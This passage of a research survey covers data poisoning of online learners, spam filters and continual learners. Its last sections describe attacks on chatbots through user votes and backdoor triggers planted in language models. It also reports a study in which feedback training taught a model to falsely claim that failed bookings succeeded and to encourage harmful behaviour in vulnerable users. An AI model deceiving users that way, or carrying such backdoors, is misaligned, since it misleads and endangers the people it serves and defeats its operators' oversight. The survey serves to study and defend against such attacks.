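Hu and Duan also tried iCaRL, a replay method, with five stored images per class for CIFAR-100. It withstood the ten shifted tasks better than EWC without the check, because the clean stored images limited how much the model changed. It did much worse than the regularisation methods when the attacker could poison every task with noise aimed at the model's most sensitive features. For this kind of attack, Hu and Duan chose the penalty to limit damage along those sensitive directions. This reduced the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100,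 but their proof of faster convergence covers only a special case in which the vulnerable directions stay the same over time.

### A certificate against an attacker who adapts

Knowing that a model will eventually converge does little to help an operator choose a learning rate. Bose and colleagues calculate a certificate, a proved upper limit on the average harm that any permitted attacker can do in the long run.

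In their model, each arriving item is poisoned with probability ε and is otherwise an honest draw from a fixed distribution. The attacker knows the current parameters θ and picks the poisoned item z from a fixed set, such as all points within a certain distance of the honest mean. The next parameters θ′ depend only on θ and the new item, so learning is a Markov process. The attacker acts as the controller of this process, steering it towards states in which the learned model performs badly.

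Nobody can try every strategy for steering it. Instead, Bose and colleagues take a function λ(θ), known as a dual function, and calculate

B = the maximum, over all θ and permitted z, of E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ)

where ℓ(θ) is the harm done in state θ and E is the average over chance. One can think of λ(θ) as a store of future harm that the attacker builds up by moving the model to θ. By the definition of B, the harm at any step is at most B plus whatever the attacker takes out of the store:

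ℓ(θₜ) ≤ B + λ(θₜ) − E[λ(θₜ₊₁)]

Adding these inequalities over many steps cancels every λ term except the first and last. If λ is bounded, the contribution of those two terms to the average shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows, so the long-run average harm is at most B, whatever the attacker does. Any such λ gives a valid upper bound, so a computer can search for the one with the lowest B. Bose and colleagues search among quadratic functions, which keeps the calculation manageable.

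The calculation is short for the moving average from the introduction. Suppose the honest data have mean 0 and variance 0.25, the attacker can send any value between −1 and 1, and 5% of the items are poisoned. Harm is the squared error of the estimate.

| Learning rate | Average harm with no attacker | With a static attacker who always sends 1 | Certified limit for any attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
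| 0.1 | 0.0132 | 0.0175 | 0.0222 |
| 0.01 | 0.0013 | 0.0039 | 0.0049 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0026 | 0.0028 |

The harm done by the best dynamic attacker must lie between the values in the last two columns, so watching the model lets an attacker do at most about a quarter more harm here. A low learning rate reduces that advantage further, but it cannot bring the harm below 0.0025, the square of the poisoned share.

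To choose settings, Bose and colleagues minimise the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the certificate. For linear classifiers, the settings are the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, which here pulls the parameters towards zero. When estimating means, they add random noise to each update and choose its shape. This requires knowing the honest distribution, which an operator seldom does, so they tune the settings on similar distributions. For example, they tuned a classifier on pairs of handwritten digits such as 4 and 9, then tested it on 1 and 7. The method therefore also depends on outside information, namely clean data from similar problems.

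They ran the classifiers on three image collections with 1% to 5% of the training data poisoned, using three types of attack. Two followed the gradient of the attacker's objective, and one flipped labels. The measured loss was always below the certificate, although a stronger attack might come closer to it. They also trained a simple model to predict how people would rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and correctness. Badly chosen settings had high certificates and were also vulnerable to the attacks, which suggests that the certificate can be used to identify bad settings before an attack.

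In tests on means in 20 dimensions, the tuned noise clearly beat no defence, but the benefit probably depended on the particular attacker in the simulation. An attacker who sees every item and every update can work out the noise, subtract it and carry on as before, so in the worst case the noise only adds to the squared error.

The image and chatbot tests used large, frozen networks only to turn pictures and text into numbers, and the certificates cover only the linear model trained on top. In the closest earlier work, Wang and Feizi study poisoning spread over time, but Bose and colleagues point out that the attacker in that work still poisons a stored dataset all at once and cannot react to the model.

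### Limiting the total corruption

Other proofs assume a limit on the total amount of corruption instead of its share. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) considers a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options, such as advertisements, and sees the result only for the one it chose. Competitors can commit click fraud, for instance by running bots that load a rival's advertisement and never click on it. The corruption budget C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the attacker makes to any option's result in that round, so turning one click into a non-click uses 1 unit of the budget.

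Standard algorithms for this problem are fragile because they decide early. One of them tries every option in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse than another. An attacker can make it drop the best option by corrupting the first few results. The number of results the attacker must corrupt grows only with the logarithm of the total number of rounds.

Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm at different speeds. The slower copies act on only a small random sample of the rounds, so little of the corruption reaches them, and their decisions can override those of the faster copies. The loss compared with always choosing the best option grows in proportion to C, even though the algorithm isn't given C. They also prove that an algorithm with the best possible performance on clean data cannot avoid losses that grow this way.

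Later work extends the result to options described by d features. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), the best achievable loss over T rounds is of the order of d√T + dC when honest results follow a fixed pattern. Learners reach it by giving less weight to data about options they are still unsure of. Without this precaution, corruption can cause far greater losses. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives cases in which a learner that gives all its data equal weight loses about C√T, or about 5,000 with 10,000 rounds and a corruption budget C of 50.

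*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) applies the weighting to learning from people's choices between two outcomes. An attacker may flip up to C of these choices, and the extra loss is again proportional to C. The proof requires rewards that are linear in known features, a setting very different from training a language model's own weights.

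A fixed budget is a reasonable assumption for an attacker who will run out of money or fake accounts. But if an attacker controls 5% of the rounds indefinitely, the budget grows with the number of rounds, T, and the average loss per round is not guaranteed to shrink.

### Letting the learner decline to answer

The two-world argument assumed that the learner has to answer. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner abstain on any item. Honest items come from a fixed distribution, and the attacker can inject as many others as it likes. The learner's error is the number of wrong answers plus the number of honest items on which it abstained, so abstaining on an injected item does not add to the error.

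The proofs also assume that every label is correct, including those on injected items. That assumption would hold for the dictionary emails in the spam example, which really were spam, but not for ratings that people deliberately falsify.

Abstention makes a large difference even for simple rules. Suppose the right rule is a cut-off on a line, with "no" below it and "yes" above. An attacker can keep sending items from the gap between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes". If the learner has to answer, some possible cut-off always makes its latest guess wrong, so it can keep making mistakes forever.

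Goel and colleagues show that a learner that knows the honest distribution can keep its total error to the order of d² log T over T items, however many the attacker injects. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cut-offs on a line and 3 for straight lines in a plane.

Without that knowledge, the error can be much larger. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that it can reach the order of √T even when d is 1. For a million items, √T is 1,000, while log T is about 14.

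The proof extends the two-world argument to many worlds. It divides the stream into about √T blocks, one of which is honest. The attacker produces all the others, and the stream looks the same whichever block is honest. Within a block, about one item in √T has the label "yes", and the learner can't tell which until it has seen one. Guessing "no" is therefore wrong about once in √T items. Abstaining falls on an honest item just as often, because one block in √T is honest. Whichever the learner chooses on each item, its wrong guesses and abstentions on honest items total about √T over the whole stream.

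The gap between log T and √T quantifies the benefit of trusted information, which few results do. But the proof for the log T figure assumes exact answers to any question about the honest distribution. Edelman and Goel note that obtaining these answers by plain sampling could require a number of samples that grows as a power of T, with an exponent that increases with d. A small trusted sample might therefore help much less.

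Knowing the distribution also removes most of the difference between static and dynamic attackers. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a learner that uses this knowledge to keep its mistakes to the order of d log T, with an average of at most two abstentions on honest items. These bounds hold even when the attacker reacts to everything the learner has done. If the distribution is unknown, the paper's best balance against a static attacker is about √(dT) errors of each kind, and it proves that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor.

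Dynamic attackers are harder to handle without that knowledge, because they can interfere with the learner's estimate of what honest data looks like. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) leaves open whether a useful guarantee exists for every family of rules with a finite VC dimension. The newer guarantees of Blanchard and colleagues against dynamic attackers cover only families with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. For a linear classifier with p inputs and a stream of T items, these guarantees include a term of p⁵ log⁵ T. With two inputs and a million items, that term alone is about 16 million, which is more than the number of items.

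## Experiments: classifiers and detectors that learn from a stream

The guarantees in the previous section cover only simple learners, so for most classifiers the evidence about poisoning comes from experiments. Researchers usually take a stored dataset, feed it to a small model in sequence as if it were arriving live, and let a simulated attacker add or change some of the items. They can then rerun the stream without the attacker and compare the results.

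The streams in this design have no real users and usually no drift, so nobody has to separate poison from honest change. The simulated attackers tend to be stronger than any on record. Some can read the model's parameters at every step. Several others know less but control nearly all of the data for a time, which makes it hard to work out what someone with a few ordinary accounts could do.

### A defence for the spam filter

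The attack on SpamBayes described in the introduction is an early example, and the attacker needed little knowledge to carry it out. Nelson and colleagues found that the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, worked better than a dictionary. They tried this list because it includes slang and frequent misspellings. When attack messages containing it made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Longer lists do more damage because the filter scores each word separately, so adding one word doesn't weaken the effect of the others.

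Nelson and colleagues then tested a defence called reject on negative impact. For each new message, the system trains one filter on 20 old messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one. It compares the two on 50 other messages, repeats this with five different samples, and leaves the new message out of training if it made the results much worse. Small training sets magnify the effect of a single message, which would hardly show among 10,000 others.

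The defence caught every dictionary email. Each kind of dictionary email caused the small filter to misjudge, on average, at least 6.8 more of the roughly 25 legitimate messages in each test. The 120 ordinary spam messages tested caused at most 4.4 more misjudgments, so a threshold between the two figures produced no false alarms. This was a small preliminary test, and the gap isn't wide. An attacker who knew the threshold might get under it by putting fewer words in each message.

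The defence did not catch the narrower attack on a rival's bid. The attack targets an email that hasn't arrived yet, and the 50 test messages are old mail on other subjects, so the filter classifies them about as accurately as before. Any check that relies on old examples will have this problem with a targeted attack, unless the examples happen to resemble the target.

A second defence adjusted the filter's score cut-offs between legitimate mail, "unsure" and spam. Dictionary emails raise the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, so spam might still score higher than legitimate mail. With the new cut-offs, legitimate mail no longer ended up in the spam folder, but the filter labelled almost all spam as "unsure", even when only 1% of the training messages were hostile, so users would have had to sort it by hand.

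It was also unclear whether spammers would use this attack. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) noted that a 2004 report had described a very similar attack and that he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. He suggested that limiting the number of words the filter learns from each message might help.

### When the attacker knows the whole stream

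Later experiments gave the attacker much more information. In the most extreme case, the attacker knows every item that will arrive, the order, the learning algorithm and any defences. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) assumed this and let the attacker change a limited number of items, keeping every feature within its normal range. The learners were linear classifiers already trained on clean data. Each had to distinguish one of four pairs: two artificial clusters of points, handwritten 1s and 7s, pictures of sandals and boots, or spam and legitimate mail.

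Wang and Chaudhuri separated two kinds of harm. If an operator trains on a stream and deploys only the final model, the attacker cares only about that model's errors. If the model is in use throughout training, as in a tool that predicts share prices, the attacker also cares about the errors it makes during that time.

The moving average from the introduction shows why this affects the timing of an attack. With a learning rate of 0.1, the last item determines 10% of the final estimate, while an item that arrived 50 steps earlier determines only about 0.05%. An attacker who wants to spoil the final estimate should therefore wait. But an early item influences every estimate that follows, and its total influence over a long stream is about ten times that of the last item, which affects only one estimate.

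When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the computed attacks on the final model usually concentrated on the end of the stream, while those on the whole run tended to concentrate on the beginning. When the learning rate fell quickly, both kinds usually concentrated on the beginning, because the first few examples then had an outsized effect on the rest of the run.

On every dataset except the artificial clusters, these attacks did more harm than flipping labels or using a method designed for offline training. The final model was easier to damage than the whole run, and a quickly falling learning rate made the learner more vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri think this is because the model then depends heavily on a few items. They suggest averaging many recent versions of the model instead of using the latest one, but did not test this.

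### Preparing a model for one bad update

An operator who monitors accuracy can stop training if it starts to fall. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, looked for an attack that does its damage before the operator can react. Their attacker sees the model's current parameters but needs to know only one later batch, called the trigger. The attacker first feeds the model data that does little visible harm but causes it to fail when it later trains on the trigger.

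A training step moves the parameters so as to reduce the model's error on the current batch. Normally this reduces the error on other data too, because the examples have a lot in common. To a first approximation, one step changes the error on test data by

−β (g_test · g_batch)

where β is the learning rate. Each g is a gradient, the direction in which the error on that data would rise fastest. The two gradients usually point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the error falls. The preparatory data keeps the test error roughly constant but makes the product for the trigger batch strongly negative. Training on the trigger then increases the error.

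Checks on single batches miss this because the fault lies in how the model will respond to the trigger. The preparatory images look almost the same as clean ones, and Pang and colleagues found that they stood out less to outlier filters than ordinary poison did. Accuracy stays within its usual range. The trigger itself can be a clean batch, so inspecting it would reveal nothing. If the operator notices the collapse and restores the previous checkpoint, the preparation will still be in the restored model.

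The largest drop came in a simulation of federated learning, where the attacker can alter the updates directly. After 1,000 preparatory steps, a single step cut accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 27.66%. In the simulation of ordinary online learning, where the attacker could make only small changes to images, the last step lowered accuracy by about 3 to 12 percentage points, which is still a large effect for one batch. Before the preparation, training on the same clean trigger had raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

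Even the smaller figures depend on assumptions that favor the attacker. The attacker usually altered every image in the preparatory batches. When the attacker altered only a tenth of them, the last step caused a drop of 2 to 6 points. Some of the larger drops also involved raising the training procedure's momentum, which determines how much of each update carries over into the next. The operator chooses that setting, so someone who only supplies data could not change it.

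### Planning without knowing the future

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, removed the attacker's knowledge of future data altogether. They treat the attack as a control problem, much like keeping a vehicle on course in changing wind. At each step the attacker sees the model and the latest honest item, and can replace that item with an altered one. The attacker tries to minimise a running total of

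λ × (how far the model is from the attacker's target) + (how much the item was altered)

where λ sets the balance between the two. To estimate what might come next, the attacker uses the honest items seen so far. The attacker plans a series of changes, makes only the first, and plans again when the next item arrives.

In a simple test, the learner had to find the centres of two clusters at −1 and +1, starting from guesses of −2 and +2. The attacker wanted to push the guesses outwards to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total cost was 3,643 with no changes to the data and 1,265 with the planning method. It was 1,256, less than 1% lower, when the attacker knew the whole stream in advance.

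The planner made large changes to the items at first, to move the model quickly, and then small ones to keep it in place. An operator would therefore have the best chance of noticing the attack near its start, when the altered items differ most from unaltered ones.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in ten tests on real data, with 300 items in each. The planner matched the all-knowing attacker in the seven tests where it could plan 80 steps ahead, but not in the three where limited computing time restricted it to 20. They allowed up to 24 hours for each run, or almost five minutes per item, which would be much too slow for a busy stream. A second method, which trained a neural network in advance to choose the changes, came close to the all-knowing attacker in most tests without planning again at each step.

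The honest data came from a fixed distribution, so the attacker could use past items to predict future ones well. Drift would make those predictions less accurate. The attacker could also rewrite every item, including those from honest users, whereas someone with an ordinary account can only add items.

### How strong an attack has to be

A similar approach can show how the long-run effect of an attack depends on its strength. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, study a "student" model that learns from labels supplied by a "teacher", which is always right. The attacker can change the labels but not the inputs. Each label is a number, and the attacker replaces it with a mixture:

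(1 − a) × correct label + a × attacker's preferred label

Suppose that the student is linear, the batches are very large and a stays constant. The student then settles a fraction a of the way from the teacher to the attacker's target. If C is the price of altering labels, the attacker chooses a to minimise

½(1 − a)² + ½Ca²

The first term penalizes falling short of the target, and the second penalizes changing the labels. The minimum is at a = 1/(1 + C), so the student moves smoothly towards the target as the penalty for changing labels decreases.

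Accuracy changes abruptly. Suppose there are two classes, labelled by positive and negative numbers, and the attacker wants every answer reversed. The student's output is then 1 − 2a times the correct output. While a is below ½, the output is too small but still has the right sign, so accuracy is 100%. Just above ½, every sign is wrong and accuracy drops to zero. An operator who looked only at accuracy would get no warning, even though the outputs shrink as a rises toward ½.

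In this simple case, accuracy collapses only once the attacker outweighs the honest labels. Small batches make the attack easier, because the attacker can concentrate the changes on the examples that will move the student most. Clean labels in the same batch make it harder. The formulas of Margiotta and colleagues give the following average distances for C = 1, on a scale where 0 is the teacher and 1 is the attacker's target.

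| Share of labels the attacker can change | Batches of 10 | Very large batches |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| A tenth | 0.23 | 0.09 |

If the student updates after every example and the attacker can change all the labels, the distance rises to 0.75. The figures for half and a tenth of the labels are for an attacker who does not adjust for the clean labels, so a better-informed attacker could increase the distance further.

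Margiotta and colleagues also attacked image classifiers that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, or cats from dogs. For the cats and dogs, they used larger networks but trained only the last layer. None of the learners had any defence. In all these tests, their accuracy collapsed once the attack passed a certain strength, and those that learned from smaller batches were easier to attack.

Margiotta and colleagues' attacker looked only one step ahead, yet did almost as well as one who knew the whole stream. Zhang and colleagues' short-sighted attacker achieved little more than no attack at all, but it considered only the cost at the current step. Margiotta and colleagues' attacker also considered the effect on the next version of the model, and gave that effect extra weight to stand in for the more distant future. The attacker tuned this weight beforehand, so a simple attack can work well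 if the attacker has had time to study the learner.

### Poisoning one task without seeing the model

In the experiments since SpamBayes, every attacker could inspect the model or predict its state exactly. A company that supplies one batch of training images to a continual learner usually can't do either. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. The attacker sees the data for one task, knows nothing about the tasks before or after it, and leaves all the labels correct. "Exemplar-free" means the learner keeps no old examples to replay.

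The attacker applies a standard image distortion, such as blur, to all the images in the task or to half of its classes, which requires no calculation. If the attacker blurs only half of the classes, the model can learn to recognise those classes by the blur instead of by what the pictures show.

In one experiment, a model learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each. It used Learning without Forgetting, a method that trains a model to keep reproducing its earlier outputs while it learns new classes. The attacker blurred the images of one of the two classes in the third task, a tenth of all the training images. Final accuracy on classes from earlier tasks was 43.8% with the attack and 62.3% without it. On classes from later tasks, it was 50.2%, compared with 63.9% without the attack.

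When Pawlak and colleagues trained a model on the same images all at once, the blur hardly affected the other classes. Clean examples of every class were present throughout that training. In the sequence of tasks, the model had only blurred and unblurred images of two classes to learn from, and no images of the other classes to keep it from forgetting them.

A buffer of 2,000 stored examples also stopped the damage from spreading to other tasks, which agrees with the replay results of Hu and Duan in the previous section. But Pawlak and colleagues point out that their setup guarantees a clean buffer before the attack, because the attacker poisons only one task. An operator could not count on a clean buffer if several suppliers were dishonest, or if one dishonest supplier provided several tasks.

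The damage varied with the learner. On CIFAR-100, blurring half the classes in one task lowered the final accuracy of Learning without Forgetting from 48.8% to 39.9%. The same attack lowered the accuracy of EWC, the penalty method from the previous section, only from 33.9% to 31.8%, though EWC was much less accurate to begin with. A stronger penalty for changing the model's earlier behaviour reduced the harm to later tasks but increased the harm to earlier ones, where there was now more accuracy to lose.

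The attacker also had to distort nearly all the images in the chosen classes, since distorting 80% did much less harm than distorting them all. A supplier who provides only part of a task's data may therefore be unable to do much harm with this method.

If one supplier does provide the whole task, ordinary testing may not reveal the attack. Operators often set aside part of the new data for validation, but here that part is blurred too, so the model scores reasonably well on it. Pawlak and colleagues instead compared the model's internal responses before and after each task, and set an alarm threshold using an early task they assumed was clean. This caught 80% of the attacks that distorted every class and 60% of those that distorted half the classes. After an alarm, the operator can restore the earlier model and skip the task.

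### Image models that adapt during use

The distortions in these tests come from a benchmark that researchers normally use for image models that adapt without labels during deployment. One common method recalculates the average and spread of the model's internal features from each incoming batch, which helps the model adjust to fog or a dirty lens.

This makes the answer for each image depend on the other images in the batch. Someone who supplies five of the 100 images in a batch contributes 5% of the average, and can shift it further by choosing images with extreme features. That could change the answers for the other 95 images. The harm can build up if the system carries its adjustments from one batch to the next.

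### Random errors in data from networked devices

The least knowledgeable attacker alters training data at random. *Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tested this attack on five streaming classifiers built from decision trees, using a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. The attack either flipped labels or added random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range. The main results compare no poisoning with poisoning of 40% and 100% of the training data, which are very large shares for a real attacker to control.

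When an attacker flipped 40% of the labels, the accuracy of one of the five classifiers fell from 89.8% to 19.1%, and that of another from 93.6% to 28.6%. A third lost about ten percentage points, and the other two stayed at 94.2%. When the attacker flipped every label, the accuracy of all five dropped to about 6%.

The two classifiers that seemed to resist the attack may have been assigning every item to the same class. If 94.2% of the test items belonged to one class, a model that always chose that class would get the same accuracy, precision and F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) as these two did. Flipping 40% of the labels would still leave that class with about 59% of them, so a model that always chose the most common class would give the same answers as before.

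Random noise gave erratic results. One classifier's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 60.7% when 40% of the items were noisy, but was 94.2% when all of them were noisy. Nwokoye and colleagues plan to repeat the runs, which would show how much of this variation is due to chance.

They also tested a defence called adversarial training, which adds extra training examples that the operator has corrupted using the attacker's method. When the attacker flipped every label, the best defended classifier had an F1 score of 0.904. With no attack, the same classifier scored 0.124 with the defence and 0.911 without it.

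The way the defence works may explain this odd result. With two classes, if the attacker has flipped every label, flipping them again produces correctly labelled copies. If there was no attack, the defence adds wrongly labelled copies to clean data. In both cases about half the labels are correct, and small details of the training procedure could determine which half the classifier fits.

Nwokoye and colleagues also ran drift detectors, which raise an alarm when a classifier's pattern of errors changes. In the label-flipping tests, none of the alarms coincided with a flipped label. This is hard to interpret, because when the attacker flipped every training label, any alarm during training had to coincide with a flipped label, so the alarms probably came from a different part of the data. The number of alarms was no better as a warning. For three of the five undefended classifiers, the most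 sensitive detector raised 13 alarms on clean data and never more than 13 when labels were flipped.

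## Experiments: language models trained on what their users say

Most of the attackers in the last section could write or alter the training examples. A chatbot's users have less control because they write only the request, and can then click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the model's answer. The operator may later train the model on the request, the answer and the click.

### From a click to a change in the weights

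The training method Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) suits this kind of data because it needs only one rated answer per request. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common alternative, needs two answers to the same request and a record of which one the person preferred.

KTO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the old one. For each rated answer it calculates

r = log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

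so an answer that has become twice as likely has r = 0.69. The loss is

1 − σ(fβ(r − z))

where f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and z is the average of r over the new model's own answers. Training reduces the loss, which makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely.

The curve flattens as r grows, so each further vote has less effect. The setting β determines how soon this happens. At β = 0.1 and z = 0, a vote's effect halves once the answer has become about 45 million times more likely. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a 20-word sentence reaches that point if each word becomes only about 2.4 times more likely.

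*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why people thought this kind of training carried little risk. Operators pool votes from many users, so one person's votes should have little effect. Earlier research suggested that training on preferences changes a model's tone, style and willingness to refuse, but not what it knows. Users can rate only what the model writes, so they can't put their own text into the training data as answers.

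### Rewarding a false statement

Hillel and colleagues at MIT and IBM tested whether an ordinary user could still teach a model something false. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes false answers and downvotes true ones. The model writes every word of these answers, as the operator intended.

The random choice makes the votes more effective, because an answer that the model never gives can't receive a thumbs-up and one that it always gives can't become more likely. In a simplified case with two possible answers, where the model gives the false one with probability p, the average effect of a vote is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½. If the model gave the false answer only 1% of the time, the attacker would need about 25 times as many votes as at p = ½ for the same initial effect.

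The models gave the planted statement about as often as the attacker would want. GPT-5 gave it in 43% of trials and Qwen 2.5-7B in 47%. Zephyr-7B, the model used for the main results, included it in 68% of its answers, sometimes with extra text.

Hillel and colleagues then trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and 1,800 from a public collection that stood in for ordinary users. For comparison, they tried an attacker with direct access to the training data, who could pair a plain question with a false answer and mark it as good. The planted material consisted of descriptions of animals that don't exist, false financial news, and code that skips a check on whether a website's security certificate is genuine.

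| Planted material | Attacker's access | Planted option chosen in multiple-choice questions | Planted material in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional animals | Direct access to the data | 97% | 93% |
| Fictional animals | Requests and votes only | 51% to 65% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | Requests and votes only | 80.7% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | Requests and votes only | 53% | 60% |

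Before training, the model chose the false statements about animals in 5% of the multiple-choice questions and the false news in 34%. Hillel and colleagues attribute the 34% to small models' tendency to make things up when a financial question is vague.

The result with direct access shows that preference training can change what a model states as fact, as well as its style. The model adopted a false claim and repeated it when asked an open question. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. An operator who used TinyMMLU as a regression test, a fixed set of questions for checking whether an update has damaged the model, would not have noticed the attack.

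The results with votes alone are weaker than they first appear. Each question about the animals offered two options, so random guessing would pick the false one half the time. At 51%, the model no longer favored the true answer but barely favored the false one. The 65% figure came from a version of the attack in which each request also included the question the attacker wanted to influence. This presumably helped the model connect the false statement with the plain question.

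That connection seems to be the main obstacle for an ordinary user. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, the false claims about animals and the economy had little effect on open-ended answers, even when 40% of the examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the planted claims appeared in 16% of the answers. Insecure code spread to open-ended tasks much more easily. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the model could already write such code and only had to do it more often, whereas a new fact has to replace what the model would otherwise have said.

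For the open-ended tests, Hillel and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth and went through the data three times instead of once, to keep the model from collapsing. Some of the difference between the results on the two kinds of question may therefore come from the training.

### Would it work on a real service?

The experiment simulated a chatbot company's feedback system. Hillel and colleagues assembled the poisoned examples with a program and checked separately that models would produce such answers. They didn't send votes to a live service or test the attack against any defences. A company could look for accounts that send hundreds of nearly identical requests, or limit how many votes it uses from each person. But the attack needs only a few hundred requests, which someone could spread over several accounts.

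The models were also small. The GPT-5 test shows that a much stronger model will write the planted statements on request, but not that training on the votes would make it believe them. The training method also matters. With DPO, Hillel and colleagues report 11% on the multiple-choice questions about animals and 5% for open-ended answers. They call this comparable to KTO, but 11% is much less than KTO's 51%, whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase.

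One person probably couldn't poison 10% of the feedback on a popular service. But when Hillel and colleagues varied the poisoned share in their tests on false news, they found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news in 73% of multiple-choice questions. They think this is because ordinary feedback is mostly about other things, so it doesn't push the model back towards the truth.

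The ordinary examples came from a general collection, so few of them would have concerned the claims the attack targeted. On a real service, though, many people would ask about the stock market, and some would downvote an invented crash. So the attack should work best on subjects that few others ask about, such as a small company or a little-known person, where people are also less likely to notice false claims.

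### Number of poisoned documents versus their share

Offline training provides further evidence that the number matters more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). They aimed to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

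Just 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents. Larger models trained on more text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter, so the poison made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text, or about one document in 600,000 if all the documents were the same length.

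Unlike the honest requests to Kloft and Laskov's detector, the clean documents did little to counteract the poison, probably because they didn't contain the trigger. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which would help offset any dilution.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the request included a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the training data contained 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or slightly different, so ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor.

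Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more than 250 examples. The open-ended tests by Hillel and colleagues suggest that some do, since even 2,000 poisoned votes had little effect. It is also unclear whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that make a model safe and helpful. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poisoned data had been spread through the training, but Souly and colleagues tested only three cases and draw no general rule.

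These results also show that offline training on text from the web isn't safe by default. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, which is far more than 250 documents. The largest dataset here would hold about 155 million documents if each were as long as the average poisoned one, so any search for poison would have to be automatic. A filter might catch long runs of random tokens, but it would have much more trouble with poison that reads like ordinary prose.

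The main consequence for field training is that popularity may protect a service less than operators assumed. An attacker doesn't necessarily need ten times as many poisoned examples when a service has ten times as many honest users, especially if the attack concerns a phrase or subject those users never mention.

### Manipulation without an attacker

Honest votes can also corrupt a model. People may upvote an answer because it flatters them, because they don't yet know that it is wrong, or because its harm will appear only later. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what happens when a model trains repeatedly on such votes. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, received thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, was trained on them with KTO, and then talked to more users. The main experiments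 began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training.

In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to ask for more information as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rewarded it for agreeing. Within a few rounds of training, the model began to encourage the harmful behavior.

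At first every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of such users to 2% in the therapy setting. The model still learned to encourage those users, while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It distinguished the two groups by cues in each user's background information.

A small calculation illustrates why so few users are enough. Suppose 2% of users reward harmful encouragement with +1 and punish good advice with −1, while everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone good advice receives an average reward of 0.96, and giving everyone harmful encouragement receives −0.96. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it rewards receives 1. This is only 0.04 more than good advice for everyone, but the reward includes no penalty for treating the groups differently. An operator watching average satisfaction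 would see a slight improvement.

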